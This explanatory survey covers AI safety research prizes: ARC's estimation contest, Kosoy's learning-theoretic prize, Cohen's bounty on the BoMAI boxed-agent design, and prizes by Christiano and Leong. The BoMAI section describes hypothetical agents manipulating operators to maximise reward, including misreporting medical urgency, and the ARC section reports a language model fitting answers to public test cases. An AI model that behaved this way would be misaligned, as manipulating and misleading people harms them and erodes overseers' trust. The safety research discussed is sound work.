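ARC had promised at least $100,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the total to $150,000. Phase 1 offered $40,000 for the three best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic idea, and Phase 2 doubled these amounts to $80,000 and $20,000.

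ARC awards the prizes for ideas at its own discretion. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says that the prizes are for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, and that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that a language model has optimized until it is unreadable. ARC encourages entrants to use language models but wants them to disclose how much they used them. If an entrant doesn't know why the code works, the write-up should label the explanation as a guess, and ARC may skip entries that make dubious claims without that label.

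ARC held the contest partly because of language models. It thought it could now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, and models are getting much better at that kind of work. In a footnote to the announcement, ARC described the problems in its earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

### Sampling wins a round

In the warm-up, most of the best entries were variants of ARC's cumulant method with learned corrections. In Phase 1, which used 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The entrant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model.

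Many of the best published entries chose their sample inputs carefully instead of at random. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies these networks' outputs by the same number, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Four teams built the same evenly spread set of 66,048 directions. Errors were around 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. One entrant then proved that, in the limit of very wide networks, no fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can beat this one by more than about 0.02%. Another gave a proof that explains why such sets work so well.

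Cumulant propagation worked less well in deeper networks. An earlier edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that errors in the means pass through each layer almost unchanged, so they accumulate. The gain from tracking third cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One team found a way to track fourth cumulants with less computation, which cut the error by 77% compared with the third-cumulant method, but the error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions.

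The leading public entry at the end of Phase 1 had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about one-eighteenth the error of plain sampling, using about half the budget. When jamesrahenry finished the survey, the entry's author had not explained how it worked. Two entries with far better scores had disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescoring, and no published technique could account for their scores.

For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says they did this to make cumulant methods more competitive, and the change seems to have worked. By 10 September, one team that tracked third cumulants and part of the fourth had reached an error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the budget, whereas plain sampling with the full budget should give roughly 10⁻⁶. The leaders were slightly more accurate and used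 about 15% of the budget.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and entrants expected the organizers to announce the winners on 15 November. The organizers decide the prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on new networks rather than by using the public standings, partly because an entry can overfit to the public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant pointed to a submission whose operation count varied across the public networks but was identical on all the private ones.

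### What each format can settle

ARC could set aside a lost round of the contest much more easily than a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture, unless the refutation exploited a flaw in the wording. At a town hall in July, ARC said it expected cumulant methods to beat carefully chosen samples in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), and no single leaderboard can disprove that. Changing the networks made sense because ARC wanted better cumulant methods. But success at 16 layers doesn't explain the failure at 32, and the matching sampling principle is supposed to cover both.

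The contest has an advantage over a bounty because ARC can measure an error without defining "mechanistic". Entrants also get credit for partial progress automatically. But they get credit for anything else that lowers their score, too. Entrants gained several per cent by rewriting the same calculation with fewer counted operations. One disclosed that a bug in the operation counter had let an entry use roughly twice as many samples, and did not put that entry forward. Another found that a language model was fitting its answers to the public test cases. ARC needed the discretionary prizes to reward the ideas it wanted, so the contest still relied on human judgment.

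The contest scores estimates of averages, which sampling does well, but ARC cares more about rare disasters. Sampling is almost useless for estimating the probability of an event that is unlikely to appear in any of the samples. ARC found that its method had a larger advantage for rare events than for averages. A loss on averages is therefore weaker evidence against the agenda than it seems, but a win wouldn't show that the method can find a rare failure in a real AI system.

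### Random networks and trained ones

Several readers objected that the contest uses random networks, while the networks people worry about are all trained. Training creates structure that may have no compact description, and a method that relies on randomness might fail on it. One reader asked what knowledge supported the bet on random networks.

ARC agreed that trained networks are the real goal, but replied that they still contain all the messiness of random ones, with richer structure on top. It added that interpretability researchers often reach a point where they can only say that something complicated happens. An algorithm that handled the random part could follow the network through training and deal with new structure as it appeared. ARC's evidence for the matching sampling principle was examples where it seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and what ARC called more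 abstract philosophical reasoning. ARC said that if good estimators don't exist even for random networks, it would rather learn that soon and give up on the project.

The reply is a good reason to start with random networks, but it gives little evidence that the method will carry over to trained ones. A trained language model's success depends on very many facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". A commenter on the no-coincidence conjecture raised this, and ARC accepted that its explanation would have to contain those regularities too. The advice might then be nearly as large as the network, which the conjecture permits because it requires only polynomial length. The commenter doubted that such an explanation would help with the hard parts of alignment, such as recognizing which outputs are catastrophic. Winer's list of what ARC still needs includes a definition of good behaviour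 and a way to handle realistic inputs rather than random ones.

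## The $50,000 prize for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

In September 2022 ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit where Vanessa Kosoy directs AI research, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to her learning-theoretic agenda. This was ten times what ARC later offered for each of its matrix questions, and a hundred times what Wentworth and Lorell offered for their conjecture on natural latents. Unlike those bounties, the prize listed eight areas of research and left entrants to find their own theorem. Over the following year ALTER received one entry, which did not win.

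### The agenda and its measure of learning

Kosoy hopes for a theory that would let people prove, from clearly stated assumptions, that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and it performs well only on average across those environments. Kosoy wants agents that a computer can run, with a guarantee for each environment they may encounter.

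Researchers usually state such guarantees as bounds on regret, which compares the agent with one that knew its environment from the start. Over T steps,

regret = expected reward of the best policy for the actual environment − expected reward of the agent

where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Some regret is unavoidable, since the agent has to find out where it is, so what matters is how fast regret grows. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and regret is √T. The agent then loses 10 units over the first 100 steps, or 10% of the maximum, but only 100 units over the first 10,000 steps, or 1%. As *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T eventually learns the best policy. For Kosoy, regret bounds therefore tell us which facts an agent can learn and how much experience it needs. One would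 want to know this about an AI system that has to learn human values.

### The terms

The eight topics were:

- a definition of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory
- models of how an AI could learn a person's values, using that definition
- infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that don't treat their own viewpoint as special
- infra-Bayesian logic
- learning agents that play games against one another in large populations
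- conjectures about when agents that reason alike will cooperate
- infra-Bayesian agents that can run programs as well as act on the world
- learning when some mistakes are irreversible

Four of the topics involve infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Each hypothesis may be partial, allowing a range of probabilities, and the agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. For example, if one option yields an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9 and another yields exactly 0.5, the agent takes the second. According to AXRP (2021), the framework also covers environments that can simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it will do.

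To show how difficult a theorem or how fruitful a definition had to be, ALTER listed four earlier results that would have been substantial enough when they were new. One was the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, so ALTER was asking outsiders to match some of the agenda's founding work. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and Kosoy, Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan would then score them. Winning required 12 points, an average of 3 out of 4 per judge.

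The deadline was 1 October 2023. People ALTER already employed or supported could not enter, which excluded some of the few who knew the material well.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Most regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Kosoy calls an irreversible step a trap, and gives jumping off a cliff as an example.

Two environments are enough to show the difficulty. In the first, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and action B leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. The best policy earns T in either environment, but the agent doesn't know which one it is in. If it chooses A with probability p, the results are:

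| Environment | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A is the good action | pT | (1 − p)T |
| B is the good action | (1 − p)T | pT |

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Every policy therefore loses at least half the possible reward in one of the environments, however long it runs. The agent can tell from the first reward which environment it is in, but by then it can't switch. If it could, it would lose at most one unit of reward by trying A once.

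A Bayesian agent can still make the best bet. If it thinks A is good with probability 90%, it takes A and expects to earn 0.9T, though it earns nothing if it is wrong. In larger environments, even finding the best bet is hard. Kosoy notes that approximating it is NP-hard in general, even when there are only a few possible environments and all of them are deterministic. The suggestion in the announcement was to study policies with a finite number of internal states, in the hope of avoiding this obstacle.

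Its other suggestion was to start from a policy that is known to be safe. Suppose the agent also has an action C, which pays 0.5, can be repeated, and lights a lamp. The lamp is green 60% of the time if A is good and 40% of the time if B is good. The agent takes C n times, then chooses A if the lamp was green more often than not, and B otherwise. By a standard inequality, the probability of a wrong choice is at most e^(−n/50). Each use of C costs half a unit, so

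regret ≤ n/2 + T e^(−n/50)

Over a million steps, an agent that uses C 691 times has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing wrongly, and its regret is at most about 350. If the lamp were equally likely to be green in both environments, waiting would not help, and it would be fairer to compare the agent with a policy that takes C forever.

The prize invited a theorem of this kind for a broad class of environments. The theorem would give an efficient algorithm and show that its regret, measured against the best policy the agent could discover by safe exploration, grows more slowly than T. An entrant would have had to decide which environments to include and which policy to use for comparison. Kosoy's 2023 overview adds that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can establish only approximately that a new action is safe. In the lamp example, too, the chance of a permanent mistake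 never quite reaches zero.

### Why there was only one entry

In reply to a question under the announcement, ALTER said that there had been one submission and that it did not merit the prize. The entrant, the topic, and whether the entry reached the panel are not public.

The mathematics was an obstacle for potential entrants. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has more than twenty books, papers and lectures on subjects from computational complexity to category theory, all as preparation for the agenda's own work. One reader of the announcement was excited about the prize but felt far from good enough to contribute.

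The timing of the overview and the reading list made this worse. Kosoy published the overview of the agenda in April 2023, when the contest had less than six months left, and acknowledged in it that most earlier writing on the agenda was technical and left people confused about its purpose. The reading list was published in November 2023, a month after the deadline. Before then, Kosoy had sent it only to people who asked.

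Other people had also tried to make the material easier to follow. Abram, in *Job Offering*, advertised a paid position to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. In *$500 Bounty/Contest*, another researcher offered $500 for an explanation of it in the language of game theory, and readers added $980. No entry did exactly that, according to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, but David Matolcsi received 75% of the prize money for a non-technical introduction. Kosoy herself does not appear to have offered smaller sums for single problems.

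The lack of mentoring probably mattered less than the prerequisites. ALTER promised no guidance, but Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals and answered technical questions online. In February 2025, she proposed a three-month mentorship programme with a stipend, weekly calls and a two-week workshop in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025). She planned to take two to four people, who needed experience of proving original theorems. In the comments, she described interest so far as "modest", even though the programme offered pay and close supervision. She later cancelled it for lack of funding.

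The breadth of the prize may have put people off too. Kosoy sees breadth as one of the agenda's strengths, because many researchers can work on different problems at once. But an entrant had to find a provable statement, prove it, and then hope that the judges considered it substantial. Someone working on ARC's matrix questions or the natural-latent conjecture could at least tell when they had finished. The 2025 programme somewhat supports this explanation. Vinayak Pathak, a researcher considering the programme, asked to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added examples.

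The prize was also small compared with the cost of a researcher. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that her two-person group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), spent about $400,000 in a year. At that rate, $50,000 pays for about three months of one person's work, and an entrant risked getting nothing. No entrant or would-be entrant seems to have published their reasons, so it is unclear which of these problems mattered most.

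### Who has made progress since

Several of the listed topics have advanced, mostly through the work of Kosoy and people she mentored. In a later review of the 2023 overview, Kosoy mentions an article by Gergely Szűcs that uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics. She had also sketched a solution to what she considered the theory's biggest problem, that its agents can't regard the running of a computation as bad.

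Hanna Gabor developed infra-Bayesian haggling, which Kosoy considered at the time to be the most promising approach to interactions between agents. Gabor was one of Kosoy's scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. MATS also achieved the prize's main aim of recruitment. According to *Agent foundations track in MATS*, one scholar from the winter 2022 cohort went on to a long-term position working on the agenda.

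The main published theorems concern learning to choose among options under infra-Bayesian uncertainty, a related problem that was not on the prize's list. In each round of a "robust bandit" problem, a learner chooses an option and an adversary picks the probabilities of its outcomes from a range the true hypothesis allows. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of the best guaranteed reward. In the earlier example with two options, a learner who earns 0.5 per round has no regret, even if the other option would have yielded 0.9.

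In a master's thesis, Kosoy showed that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of these problems. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions. Neither work showed that a computer could find the right choices quickly. Kosoy had listed this as an open question in 2023.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, answered it for one special case. Their first algorithm plays the same option for a block of n rounds, then checks whether the average outcome fits what it has already seen. Only about log n blocks can bring a surprise, and each costs at most about n. In the other blocks, the learner loses about 1/√n per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

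n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), giving regret of the same order. A better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough, and reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, that is a reduction from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after the researchers gave it their accumulated notes.

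Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of possible outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard. Pathak, who had asked about the cancelled mentoring programme, was by then a member of CORAL.

People outside Kosoy's group have also contributed. Fourteen participants and a mentor, working through SPAR, another mentoring programme, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). Their agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in a test with unknown probabilities.

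None of these results solves the problem of traps, because in bandit problems and in the problems Aryal and colleagues tested, the agent faces the same choices every round. Kosoy's main hope for traps is an agent that can run programs as well as act. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error and use what it learned to plan its riskier actions. This might help with the NP-hardness, but it would not help an agent that has to choose between A and B with no lamp, because that agent lacks information about its environment, not computing power. In the later review, Kosoy called this approach increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still to come.

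## Payments for refuting an argument, and other offers by individuals

Kosoy's prize was for a theorem about agents that learn safely when some mistakes are permanent. Three years earlier, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher working with Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, had written up a design for such an agent and offered to pay people who found problems with it. In his early 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he promised at least $15 per comment, up to a total of $365, divided according to the comments' quality. If one person found an error and another fixed it, both could expect similar prizes. Cohen wanted the criticism before he put the paper where academics would cite it.

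### An agent confined to one room and one episode

An agent that maximizes its long-run reward has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward, and to stop people from taking that control back. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design meant to remove that reason. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward. Its text can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed.

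In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions. These episodes are more likely when the agent expects to learn more from them. Cohen explained in the comments that an agent curious enough to explore by itself would have to try killing everyone, to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also proved that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. The number of episodes that the mentor controls therefore grows no faster than the square root of the total, and the mentor's share shrinks towards zero. Both results assume that the agent gives the true description of the world some probability from the start. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider so many possible worlds that no real computer could run it.

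BoMAI learns from experience where its rewards come from, and two explanations fit equally well as long as nobody tampers with the computer. The reward could be the number the operator types, or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. The safety proof has to resolve this ambiguity, because an agent that believed the second explanation might trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory.

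Cohen and colleagues rule out the memory explanation with a penalty on memory use. Each of the agent's candidate models of the world is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less likely. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells.

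The proof assumes that this is always so, meaning that every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind uses more memory than the true model. The rest is short:

1. The model that the agent relies on eventually becomes accurate enough for the assumption to apply.
2. If β is small enough, that model eventually uses no more memory than the true one, with probability close to 1.
3. An accurate harmful model would use more memory, so the agent eventually stops relying on harmful models.

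As evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model. But the assumption covers every accurate model, so one compact exception would invalidate the proof.

### The objections Cohen paid for

The version that Cohen first posted penalized computing time instead of memory and needed four assumptions. It also had an "amnesia antechamber" for the operator. The post drew more than 200 comments, and Cohen paid for eight objections:

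| Objection | Commenter | Award |
|---|---|---|
| A program that simulates aliens may be a short way to predict accurately | Wei Dai | $120 |
| The prior has a loophole for calculations done in advance | Paul Christiano | $90 |
| The agent may have dangerous side effects outside the room | Wei Dai | $40 |
| Simulated aliens could turn simple models into fast ones | Paul Christiano | $35 |
| The word "benign" claims too much | Wei Dai | $20 |
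| Answers may look good without being good | Paul Christiano | $20 |
| The agent may simulate beings that suffer | cousin_it | $20 |
| Work done to predict the operator may also help to predict the outside world | David Krueger | $20 |

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, raised the objection that drew the largest payment. An ordinary computer seems to need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics, so the time penalty would make the true model extremely improbable. BoMAI would favor a faster approximation, and the shortest program that produces one might be a simulation of an alien superintelligence. The aliens could predict the operator accurately until BoMAI relied on them, then change their predictions so that BoMAI manipulated the operator on their behalf.

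Cohen replied that the aliens would have to use some prediction method, and a program that ran this method directly would be faster. Wei Dai answered that the direct program might be much longer. For example, the shortest program that gets a robot off a planet without technology and to another star is probably a general intelligence that solves problems as they come up, because a list of all the solutions would take far more space. Christiano made the same point by counting bits. If physics takes n bits to describe and a good fast approximation takes many more, a program that can reason needs only the n bits, since it can work out the approximation itself.

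Cohen answered that a program that does science must be shorter than one that does science and then betrays its user. The disagreement seems to be about whether a program can do science that well without having goals of its own. Nobody in the thread could settle this. Cohen put the chance that goal-directed programs would take over his original prior at about one in five, which he considered very high, so he conceded the point.

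The theorem holds despite the objection. Whenever the aliens' predictions go wrong, their model loses probability, so they can cause trouble only a finite number of times, though the first time could be a catastrophe. The same reasoning led one commenter to doubt that the proof needed its special prior, since bad models would eventually lose probability without it. Cohen replied that he wanted the agent to reject bad models without first trying what they recommended.

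Christiano's $90 objection was much easier to check. The prior penalized the time a model took to run, but not the time it took to write the model's program. A program could therefore calculate its predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table, which would add only a few bits to its length. Christiano estimated that an honest simulation takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode, so even with β = 0.999 the penalty divides its probability by about e^(10¹²). The honest model would become the more probable one only when N was so large that no trillion-bit program could specify it. Cohen had thought about such tables but didn't recall noticing how bad the problem was before the limit.

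Other awards concerned gaps between what the theorem guarantees and what people would want from the machine. BoMAI would still manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could, which is why Wei Dai disliked the word "benign". If asked whether someone's symptoms needed emergency treatment, it would say no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. It might also persuade the operator of a harmful world view that then spread outside. Cohen thought this unlikely because nothing in the design selects for ideas that spread, but agreed that the worry was reasonable, as was the worry that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

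Wei Dai also asked what questions Cohen would put to such a system. Cohen suggested asking it for a cancer research proposal, testing the proposal, and then asking again with what the researchers had learned. In July 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, according to LessWrong's list of closed bounties.

Cohen revised the paper in May 2019. He replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the title, strengthened one assumption, and changed the prior in response to Christiano. For the version published in 2020, he changed the prior again, this time to use the penalty on memory, and no longer needed two of the earlier assumptions or the antechamber. In the extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter thank Wei Dai and Christiano for their feedback.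 The theorem still gives no episode by which the agent becomes unambitious, so the worry about what happens before then remains.

Wentworth and Lorell could check a counterexample to their exact conjecture, but Cohen had to decide how much to pay for objections that nobody had proved. His largest payment was for an objection he still partly disputed.

### Christiano's $10,000 for reasons to give up

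Christiano had set himself a similar task in March 2018, when *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment was doomed. In this approach, iterated amplification, a person solves problems with help from copies of an AI model, a new model learns to do the same work faster, and the cycle repeats. Christiano promised to pick one to three favourites but didn't promise that his decisions would be "defensible". He most wanted critics to try the natural replies to their own objections and show that these failed. He wrote that a mathematical proof alone probably wouldn't convince him, because the problem can be formalized in too many ways. Wei Dai won $5,000 for discussing how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that splitting a manipulative input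 among many workers may protect each of them, while the system as a whole still runs the malicious program hidden in the input. William_S won the other $2,000 for clearly explaining a constraint on the design. Christiano said the entries had clarified his thinking, but he didn't call any of them fatal to his approach.

### Leong's prize on counterfactuals

In January 2022 Chris Leong, who also works on AI safety, offered $1,000 for the best post about Leong's view that counterfactuals make sense only to somebody who already reasons with them. A counterfactual describes what would happen if something were different, and an agent uses counterfactuals to compare actions it could take. To justify a way of thinking, we imagine adopting other ways of thinking and ask how each would do in various circumstances, and both steps use counterfactuals. Leong thought that confusion about this was holding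 up decision theory. For example, MIRI's functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would follow if its own reasoning had a different result, and nobody knows exactly how to construct such counterfactuals.

Entries could defend the claim, attack it, draw out its consequences or review the literature. Another $100 would go to the best short piece. Leong judged the entries alone and admitted to some bias, but thought the sum too small to justify finding outside judges. One reader felt their views on decision theory kept them from writing anything that would count as engaging with the claim. Leong replied that an entry could argue that every reason for the claim was false.

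The user tailcalled won with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022). The post argues that causality is a real feature of the universe and that people make up counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a causal model, because they are useful. It also sketches a proof that, when someone chooses a program for an AI, the results are better the more of its decisions the program makes by causal decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected effects. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, that computing power is unlimited, and that the person choosing cares only about consequences.

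The proof still uses counterfactuals, because the person has to compare programs. tailcalled therefore turned to evolution, which produces many slightly different organisms without reasoning about alternatives. Those that reason causally have more offspring and become common. tailcalled conceded that saying these organisms multiplied because of how they reasoned may bring back some circularity. A commenter objected that judging one decision theory better than another already requires a decision theory.

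Evolution may explain why people use counterfactuals, but Leong had asked how anyone could justify or understand them without using them. Leong could therefore accept much of the entry and keep the circular view, and seems to have done so. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, posted in July 2022, still starts from that view and mentions tailcalled's criticism only in a footnote.

A call with another researcher, Stephen Casper, got Leong unstuck. In a post that Casper shared, someone outside the universe uses causal decision theory to choose a program for an agent inside it, and concludes that the agent should follow functional decision theory. Leong decided that it might be acceptable to use a theory to argue for its own replacement, since everybody has to start reasoning from some framework and can revise it later.

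tailcalled's proof also has an outsider choosing a program, but it favours causal decision theory. The difference probably lies in the assumption that the program affects the world only through its outputs. tailcalled noted that this fails if, for instance, the code is public, because others can then read it and react to what it is going to do.

### New derivations of known laws

Some purely mathematical offers also depend on the poster's taste. In *Erdős Problems in Algorithmic Probability* (2023), Aidan Rocke and Alexander Kolpakov offered $1,000 for each of two results to be derived from algorithmic probability, a theory that considers data more probable if a short program can produce it. The first was Benford's law, which says that in many datasets about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The second was Selberg's identity, a formula about prime numbers that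 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős used in an elementary proof of the prime number theorem. Mathematicians proved the identity in the 1940s, but Rocke and Kolpakov called its true meaning a mystery. The prizes would go to the best submission under 30 pages in each category, judged on clarity, correctness and concision. Entries were due in September 2024 and the awards on 1 January 2025. The announcement names no winners. LessWrong still listed the offer as active that spring, but its list also included ARC's matrix prize, which had closed in 2023.
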